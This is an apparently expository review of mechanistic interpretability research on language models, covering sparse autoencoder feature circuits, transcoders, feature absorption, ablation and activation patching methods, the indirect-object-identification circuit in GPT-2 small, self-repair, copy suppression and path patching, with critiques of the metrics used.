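In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first released in 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), a team of university and independent researchers, used SAE features as the nodes of circuits. They studied how Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B predict "has" or "have" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". To estimate each feature's effect on the prediction, they multiplied the change in its activation between a singular and a plural phrase by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This approximates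 patching every feature separately, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuits on sentence pairs that had not been used to find them. About 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

The comparison with neurons makes the features look somewhat better than they are. An error term is everything in an activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so one such node can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues reported that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance. They also said that they had left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words that differ between the two sets of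 sentences.

Their readable account of the algorithm comes from much smaller circuits. In this account, some features detect whether the subject is plural and others carry this information past a relative clause. They kept the circuits to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma so that people could label every node. Each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it reproduced about a fifth of the model's performance when they ablated everything else. The account may well be right about that fifth, but it doesn't cover most of the behaviour.

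A more practical experiment tested the labels themselves. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The classifier mostly learned gender. They read the top examples and output effects of the 67 features in its Pythia circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then measured accuracy on biographies balanced by gender:

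| Features removed from Pythia | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 random features | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 that people judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 chosen using the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |

The random control is rather easy to beat, since few features in a large dictionary have anything to do with these biographies. The last row is more impressive because people using only the features' labels did as well as an automatic selection that had access to the right answers. If the labels had been badly wrong, the classifier would have lost information about profession or kept using gender. Marks and colleagues gave up on the experiment with neurons because almost none were interpretable enough to judge.

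### Guessing a feature's meaning without seeing the text

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed what the network learns to reproduce. An SAE reproduces its own input, while a transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output, with the same kind of sparsity penalty. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer. One feature's direct contribution to a later one is then a simple product:

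contribution = earlier feature's activation × fixed connection strength

The connection strength depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Researchers can use it to predict what a feature responds to before looking at any examples.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine blind case studies in GPT-2 small. They picked features at random and guessed what each responded to from connections and activations, without reading the text. They reasoned that someone who has already read a feature's top-activating examples tends to notice only the parts of a circuit that fit those examples. For one feature, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it activated on semicolons in academic citations, and its top-activating examples confirmed this.

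The researchers counted five of their guesses as successes, two as near-successes and two as failures. One success was a prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable, apart from sometimes activating on Cyrillic text. In one failure, they guessed "biology" for a feature that responds to academic subjects in general. They graded the guesses themselves and did not measure how often someone would guess right without the circuit. But community studies rarely make predictions that can fail this clearly, and the failures are as informative as the successes.

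A nearly correct guess also revealed a flaw in the transcoders. The team guessed that a feature responded to past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it responded to "caught". In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When the team substituted transcoders for the earlier MLP layers, the values became 16.5 and 9.0, so the substitution lost most of a grammatical distinction that the original model makes.

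"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" reports a blind comparison of 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features, in which 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features were judged interpretable. The judgments relied on top examples, so they share the weaknesses of that method. The paper also reports a causal test on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which removed all but a few features or neurons from one MLP layer. Keeping a handful of transcoder features preserved more of the model's preference for later years than keeping the same number of neurons. Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added, and the paper plots the results with and without it.

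### SAEs on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated Anthropic's random-weights control on a larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They scored explanations for 100 features per SAE.

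In the larger models, features from trained and random copies scored about the same. When the team instead gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, scores fell almost to chance, so the test could detect a lack of structure. A likely explanation is that language is already sparse. A particular word is absent from most text, and a random network passes on enough information about the current token for an SAE to find a feature for that word, which a language model can easily describe.

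A high average explanation score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. This objection applies less strongly to Cunningham and colleagues' scores, because most of them came from Pythia-70M, and Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random copies for small models. That gap agrees with Bricken and colleagues' one-layer result. The objection also doesn't undermine the finding that SAE features beat PCA and ICA on the same model, or the results of the ablations and the biography experiment, which measured effects on what a trained model does.

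Heap and colleagues say that trained models yield richer features than random ones. They measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models this number rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in random models most features responded to only one or a few tokens. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

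### Absorption and the comparison with probes

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty can itself make a feature misleading. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", at right angles and each of length 1, and its activations on "short" are the sum of the two. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2α. A single feature pointing along the sum needs one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then becomes inactive on "short", because the "short" feature has absorbed the "starts with S" direction.

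Chanin and colleagues produced feature absorption in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more common one, the SAE latent for the common feature stopped activating whenever both were present, and the latent for the rarer feature absorbed the common feature's direction.

"A is for Absorption" reports feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and removing it reduced the model's ability to name the correct first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once the "starts with S" component was taken out of the "short" feature, removing that feature no longer had much effect. Absorption occurred in every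 SAE tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

The result undermines the inference from "this feature activates on S words" to "this feature is how the model represents starting with S". It also makes an inactive feature weak evidence that the concept is absent, which matters for using SAEs to detect deception. It does not contradict the claim that a feature responds to one thing when it is active. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that their Arabic feature did not activate on the prefix "al-", while another Arabic feature did. They focused more on showing that features activated only in the right context, because their main claim was that features mix fewer meanings than neurons do.

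Chanin and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes trained on the same activations to recognise a token's first letter. No SAE they tested matched the probes. Features in very sparse SAEs tended to miss many cases, while those in less sparse SAEs tended to activate on too many wrong tokens. A probe is therefore a sensible first choice for detecting a known property when labelled examples are available.

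Marks and colleagues answer this kind of comparison by arguing that a probe requires someone to think of the property beforehand, while an SAE can reveal one that nobody expected. Their biography experiment supports this well, because the labelled data contained nothing to separate gender from profession. In the same experiment on Gemma, however, a rival method that classifies biographies by their similarity to a set of named concepts reached 90.2% on profession, against 76.0% after removing SAE features. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data, with those features still removed, raised the SAE result to 95.0%.

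### Different dictionaries from the same model

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE, but others improved its reconstruction when added, which means they carried information it had lacked. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a critique of undisclosed causal assumptions, reports that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one.

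A smaller dictionary naturally leaves out some features. More surprisingly, the larger dictionary's features were often not basic. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, many broke down into combinations of simpler ones.

The random starting point of training also affects which features an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only this starting point and kept the model, data and size the same. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. SAEs with the penalty that Cunningham and colleagues used were more stable than a newer type that fixes the number of active features. Anthropic's close match between Arabic features in two models is still a real result, but most features may not replicate so well.

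Lin and Liu argue that Anthropic's work relied on an unstated assumption that SAEs recover the model's true features. This is only partly fair to Bricken and colleagues, who explicitly left open whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. Paulo and Belrose favour the second view, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task. If features are just a convenient description, the biography experiment is no weaker if another SAE would have divided gender into different features, as long as removing those features has the same effect.

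Cunningham and colleagues' most ambitious hope was that their work would be a step towards listing all of a model's features, and so guaranteeing that the model would not behave dangerously. The evidence gives less support to this hope, because the guarantee would require a complete list, and training a sparse autoencoder with a new random seed changes most of the features it finds.

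## Removing components and measuring what remains

Community researchers often removed, or ablated, parts of a model, both to find circuits and to test them. The most influential example was Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the IOI circuit as the most studied circuit in any language model.

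### What to put in a component's place

Removing an attention head requires choosing what to put into the residual stream in place of its output. Suppose a head writes 11 along some direction when a sentence repeats a name and 9 when it doesn't.

Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. This removes the information, which lies in the difference between 9 and 11, but also removes the baseline of about 9 that is always present. Later layers may have learned to rely on that baseline, so the model can perform worse for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results.

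Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a chosen set of texts. This removes whatever varies within the set and keeps whatever is constant. For example, a head might output 11 when a text repeats a name and 9 when it doesn't. If half the texts repeat a name, the average is 10, and the ablation removes the information about repetition. If every text repeats a name, the average is 11, and the ablation leaves that information in place.

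Resampling ablation replaces an attention head's output with the output the same head produces on a different text. The model does produce this value on some input, whereas it may never produce the average used in mean ablation. The result depends on which text the researcher draws, so one draw is not enough. If the researcher chooses the other text deliberately, resampling ablation is the same operation as activation patching.

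The choice of texts to average over can affect which heads look important. An early version of the IOI study replaced each ablated head's output with its average over IOI sentences, all of which repeat a name. The averages no longer identified the repeated name, but they still carried the information that a name was repeated. Ablating the heads that detect repetition therefore had little effect, and those heads looked unimportant.

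For the published version, the team averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They took a separate average for each sentence template so that a head's average output at a verb, for example, would not replace its output at a noun.

### Removing the circuit or removing everything else

Ablating a circuit tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also start from an altered input, on which the behaviour is absent, and copy in activations from the original. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations:

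| Input | What the researcher replaces | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Original | Everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Altered | The circuit, with original activations | The behaviour returns |
| Altered | Everything else, with original activations | The behaviour stays absent |

The second and third tests both measure sufficiency, but the third is more lenient because the rest of the model still runs and can use the circuit's original activations. Information can therefore reach the output by routes outside the circuit.

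A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, as when a model has two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the model needs two different mechanisms at once. A researcher who tests only for necessity or only for sufficiency can't tell these cases apart from simpler ones.

### The 26 heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them to the circuit. They worked backwards from the logits to find which heads affected the output, then which heads affected those. The roles below refer to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

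| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Write each token's identity at the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
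| Name Mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the Name Movers are disabled |

The S in S-Inhibition stands for subject, which is John here. The evidence for the S-Inhibition Heads is particularly good because the team predicted what would happen if the heads carried the wrong information. They suspected that the heads send two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. They then replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the other name.

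The logit difference started at 3.55 in favor of Mary. It fell to 1.77 when the name signal was wrong and to −0.99 when the position signal was wrong. With both wrong it was −3.16, so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. If the heads were only useful in a general way, disturbing them would have made the model less certain but probably would not have reversed its answer.

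The team had weaker evidence for the earliest heads. They checked that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads behave as expected on random token sequences, but ran out of time to confirm from the weights how these heads work. They also did not find out how the Induction Heads' output comes to act as a position signal.

The circuit contains no MLP layers, and the experiments testing it left all of them running. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions. But ablating every MLP layer after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads are at best sufficient when all the MLPs are also running.

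### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average and compared the logit difference with the full model's. Later researchers usually express the result as a percentage:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (correct logit − wrong logit, in the circuit) / (correct logit − wrong logit, in the full model)

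The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit averaged 0.46 less, so the circuit recovered 3.10 / 3.56 = 87% of the full model's score. The odds favoring the right name dropped from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1. A circuit with no preference between the two names would score 0%.

The score can also exceed 100%. When the team removed the two Negative Name Movers from the circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, or 114% of the model's. The reduced circuit outperforms the model on the task, so it describes the model less accurately than the original circuit does.

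The team also built a smaller circuit from 13 of the heads, leaving out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and some of the less clear-cut heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, probably because leaving out heads that lower the right name's logit made up for leaving out heads that raise it. A researcher who judged by faithfulness alone would choose the smaller circuit and miss the mechanisms in the other 13 heads.

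Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. The researcher removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model:

incompleteness = | logit difference of circuit without K − logit difference of model without K |

Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one. Removing that copy destroys the circuit's performance, but the model can still use the other copy, so the score is high. A complete circuit should have a low score for every possible K.

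The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the team tested ten random sets and each class of heads. The 26-head circuit scored well on both. The 13-head circuit did much worse, which is the main evidence that the additional heads belong. The team then searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set consisted of two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. On this hardest test, the 26-head circuit did no better than the 13-head one, and the team could not say what was missing. A later causal scrubbing test also suggested that the circuit was incomplete.

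The third criterion, minimality, is that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing that head as well would change the circuit's logit difference. For every head, they found a set that produced a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

This test is easy to pass. The team could choose a different set for each head, and two of the Backup Name Movers passed with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores the direction of the change. Removing the third Name Mover after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although that head's supposed role is to increase it. The test would be more informative if the team also reported how many heads outside the circuit could pass.

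### Sentences designed to fool the model

If the model finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, then repeating both names should make it less accurate. To test this, the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

| Sentences | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
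|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| John mentioned once more | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Mary mentioned once more | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that not just any extra sentence would have confused the model. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, the researchers made a prediction about new inputs, which few community studies did.

The result also shows that the explanation is incomplete. With both names repeated, the algorithm would discard both and have nothing to output, yet the model still ranked the right name above the other 76.6% of the time. The team noticed that on these sentences the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

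### What an average can hide

Lawrence Chan, a researcher who had helped the team respond to peer reviewers, assessed the study for LessWrong's annual review in a comment collected in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*. He praised it as one of the first attempts to explain a nontrivial behaviour in a real language model, but had several reservations.

The paper originally defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John". According to Chan, the team clarified this late in the process, largely because of one critical reviewer at ICLR. The conference's chairs also asked the team to discuss limitations more critically, and to justify its claims or stop overstating them. On the conference's website, Wang and colleagues still count 28 heads and say the task "requires logical reasoning", although the paper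 counts 26 and does not use that phrase.

The model almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% when the model must predict the right name as the next token. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between two names does not explain why it predicts a name at all.

Chan also objected to averaging the logit difference across sentences. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two sentences, and the circuit's is 7 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit recovers 100% of the average despite being off by 3.5 on both. Chan wrote that the IOI circuit does not perform well if one instead measures the size of the error on each sentence and averages those sizes.

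Chan nevertheless considered the average the right measure for this study, because some of the variation between sentences may be noise, and explaining good performance doesn't require explaining noise. This seems reasonable for learning how the model usually succeeds, but less so for predicting when it will fail, as Chan also acknowledged.

Some of the variation is clearly not noise. For *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post written during the MATS programme in summer 2024, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that fit half of the original templates' word orders. The model preferred the wrong name in a noticeable fraction of them, and the failures depended on which names were used. As ronakrm puts it, "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI". A circuit that got Lisa's sentences right would raise the average logit difference but describe the model less accurately.

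Chan's broadest criticism was that a high percentage can conceal a large loss of ability. In Chan's example, random guessing has a log loss of 10 nats, the full model has 2.1, and the part of the model that an explanation keeps has 2.6:

loss recovered = (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9 = 93.7%

A model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might have a loss of 2.6 nats. If the behaviour of interest appears only in the most capable models, an explanation that recovers 93.7% could miss it entirely. The percentage looks high because the baseline is random guessing. Even a very small model does far better than that, so most of the 7.4 nats are easy to recover.

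Chan made this point about circuit research in general. It matters less for IOI, because a circuit that prefers the right name at 22 to 1 is still doing the task. But it is a good reason to report the loss or logit difference alongside the percentage, ideally with the size of an ordinary model that performs equally well. The percentage also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, as Miller and colleagues found when they re-scored the IOI circuit.

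### When other components take over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, other heads compensated so well that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They selected the eight heads with the largest effects after the ablation and called them Backup Name Movers. Four of these resemble the Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly track the subject. The Negative Name Movers also became less negative.

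Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common such compensation is in ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by about that amount. They define the difference as self-repair:

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

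For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The measured drop is 60% smaller than the head's direct contribution.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaced individual heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, in models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama. For each head, it examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In every model, ablating many of the heads in the later layers led to self-repair, meaning that later components compensated for the lost head. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it was so strong that the model did better without the head. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect had no clear relationship to the result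 of ablation.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained without dropout.

Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger after the division. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21. The rescaling has made up more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changed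 its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but warned against treating the figure as precise. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, shrank the residual stream on 91% of the tokens studied under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

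Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they differed between texts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

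Whether ablation gives the wrong answer in such a case is debatable. The model does lose only 0.3 without the head, so the number correctly measures the effect of deleting it. But it is a poor measure of what the head was doing in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that a component in this situation has a single "true effect".

Self-repair seems less worrying when the goal is to find circuits, because researchers mostly need to know which components matter, and the important ones usually have much larger effects than the rest. A head that loses half of its apparent importance to self-repair will usually still stand out. Heads near the cut-off and narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the Name Movers, are more of a problem. Comparing a head's direct effect with the result of ablating it will reveal many of these cases, and ablating several similar heads together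 will reveal others.

### One head's role in ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that the Negative Name Movers help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a community study by mostly independent researchers, investigated one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. It tried to explain the head's behaviour across all the text the model might see, and to measure how much of that behaviour the explanation covered.

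"Copy Suppression" (McDougall et al., 2023) claims that attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's role in the indirect object identification (IOI) task is an instance of the same behavior: the Name Mover heads predict "Mary", so it lowers the logit of "Mary".

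The weights support both halves of this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting the token, the head's weights favour attention to that same token over all others. This second match was much weaker when the team replaced the prediction with the current token's representation, which suggests that the head isn't only matching similar vectors. The team needed to check this because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

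To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything about it except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept its output only where it lowered the logit of the token it was attending to. They then measured how far the model's predictions shifted, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

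effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left) / (shift with the head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attention gave 95.2%. On the 1% of tokens where the head mattered most, the full test gave 88.1%.

These figures are more useful than a typical label because they measure how much is missing and apply to text that nobody chose to suit the explanation. They are easy to misread, though, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. The unexplained 23.1% therefore corresponds to logit errors about half as large (√0.231 ≈ 0.48) as those from removing the head. The attention part of the test is also somewhat lenient, since it keeps the head's real attention to the selected tokens without requiring the explanation to predict its strength. A stricter version, based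 on the directions that represent predicted tokens, recovered less. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair in the IOI task. Ablating the Name Movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two negative heads lower its logit less. These two heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The Backup Name Movers instead compensate by attending more to a name once the Name Movers stop copying it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads detect the copying through the direction that represents the predicted name. Removing that direction made little difference for most of these heads, so the signal they respond to remained unknown.

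## Tracing effects along paths between components

Ablating a head shows its total effect, but not which later components pass that effect on. To identify those components, researchers copy activations between runs on two different prompts, then restrict the copy to a single connection or path.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the basic technique with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that identify the landmark, a researcher would:

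1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations;
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one;
3. see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeat this for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about a location. A component that only tracks the language has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little. Zero ablation would remove everything the component contributes, including information about the language. Researchers can choose a different second prompt to isolate something else. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate the components that track language, and patching from a version that changes "in the city of" to "in the country of" would locate those that select which fact to recall.

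Because of this selectivity, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden can reveal how a model connects each leader to a country, but not how it determines that the answer should be a country.

Results also depend on the measure of success. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead when the model starts out confident in the wrong answer. Any patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions will then seem to help the right answer, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

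### Restoring is not the reverse of corrupting

Researchers can patch single components in either direction, just as they can with whole circuits. Denoising copies an activation from the original ("clean") prompt into a run on the altered ("corrupted") one, and noising does the reverse.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose that component C produces the behaviour using signals from A and B:

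| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| Restore B alone | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| Corrupt A alone | Behaviour disappears | No effect |
| Corrupt B alone | Behaviour disappears | No effect |

Patching C works in every case, but a researcher who only restores components will miss A and B when C needs both. One who only corrupts components will miss A and B when either is enough. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the case where C needs both inputs, and the Name Movers and their backups resemble the case where either is enough.

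Restoring a component can also credit it with work done by earlier components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron recognises the combination and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. The neuron is sufficient in this sense, but it needs the head to recognise the phrase. Corrupting the components one at a time would identify both.

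Software still treats noising and denoising as separate tests. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, labels noising a measure of necessity and denoising a measure of sufficiency.

### From components to paths

If patching head A changes the output, and so does patching a later head B that reads A's output, A may act through B, or it may act directly while B only strengthens or dampens the result in response to A. Researchers can distinguish these cases by patching only the direct connection from A to the output, but not by patching whole components.

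*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search over such connections, or edges. The search starts at the output, tests each incoming edge, keeps those that matter, and then repeats this for the components those edges come from.

A list of important edges doesn't show whether information travels along a whole path. The edges from A to B and from B to C may both matter even if no information from A reaches C, because B could be sending C information from elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to test the whole path. Wang and colleagues introduced a simple form of path patching in their IOI study, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output.

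Their method gives each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to a running total, the output is:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path, so researchers can number the copies and change them separately:

output = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. The copies on those paths keep the original input, and all other copies receive a different one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

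For example, suppose that f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the original input is 1 and the replacement is 0. The intact network outputs (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12, and replacing every copy gives 0. Someone who thinks that f₁ ignores f₀ would replace only x₁, which gives (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4. The error is 8, so the hypothesis does badly:

proportion explained = 1 − (average error under the hypothesis) / (average error with every copy replaced) = 1 − 8/12 = 33%

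Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the size of the error on each example, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel as they could in the IOI study's average. A perfect score still shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If a majority vote among identical components determines a model's output, any majority of them will explain 100% of the behaviour, and the rest will look irrelevant.

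### Induction heads and a habit with numbers

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood Research first tested a well-known account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Nathan" appeared earlier and the text now reads "N", an induction head finds what followed "N" last time and predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position, and the induction head finds the position whose record matches the current token.

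Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They measured its loss on passages from 100,000 web texts that it had not trained on. A score of 0% meant that an account did no better than assuming the two induction heads were irrelevant, and 100% meant that it reproduced the loss on every token.

| Account of the two induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Simplest account | 28.2% |
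| Also allows information about the same tokens to arrive through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also allows matching on several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also allows one head to copy earlier tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The simplest account has separate parts for what the heads search for, how they match it and what they copy. Tested one at a time, these parts scored 49%, 53% and 64%, compared with 28.2% when tested together. Researchers who check each part of an explanation separately may therefore overestimate how accurate the whole explanation is.

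The last refinement came from looking at where the predictions went wrong. One of the induction heads seemed to raise the probability of any earlier token that was likely to recur, regardless of what came before it. The higher scores come with weaker claims, because each refinement allows more paths. The 28.2% is still a useful finding, since it shows that the simplest account describes something these heads really do but leaves out most of what they contribute on ordinary text.

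The team also studied how GPT-2 continues "The organization estimates that 40-", where it tends to predict a number somewhat larger than 40. They varied the number in the prompt and patched one head at a time, then compared this with an older method that adds random noise to the number's embedding.

Adding noise to the input implicated more heads than substituting a different number did. When head 5.6 (head 6 in layer 5, counting from 0) ran on the noisy input, the probability that GPT-2 small would continue with any number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. For head 6.1, it fell to 83.9%. When the researchers substituted a different number, the probability stayed at about 88% for both heads. The two heads probably help the model recognise that there is a number, without conveying which one.

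When only heads 9.1 and 8.8 received the original number, they explained 72.8% of the behaviour. When eight of the 144 heads received it, they explained 98.0%. The MLP layers kept running throughout, so this result identifies the heads that carry the number but not the components that determine what comes next.

### The docstring circuit

As part of the MATS programme, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) used patching to follow information through a small model in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Nanda had trained the model on ordinary text and Python code. Each prompt was a function with randomly chosen argument names, such as load, size, files and last, followed by a docstring documenting them one line at a time. After the lines for load and size, the model should predict "files". It predicted the correct name on about 75% of such prompts.

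The model could find the answer by looking up "size" in the function's definition and copying the next argument, by counting the lines, or by ruling out the arguments already documented. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that it used at least the first two methods. To study the first, they added arguments to the definition that would make the other methods fail. Accuracy dropped to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

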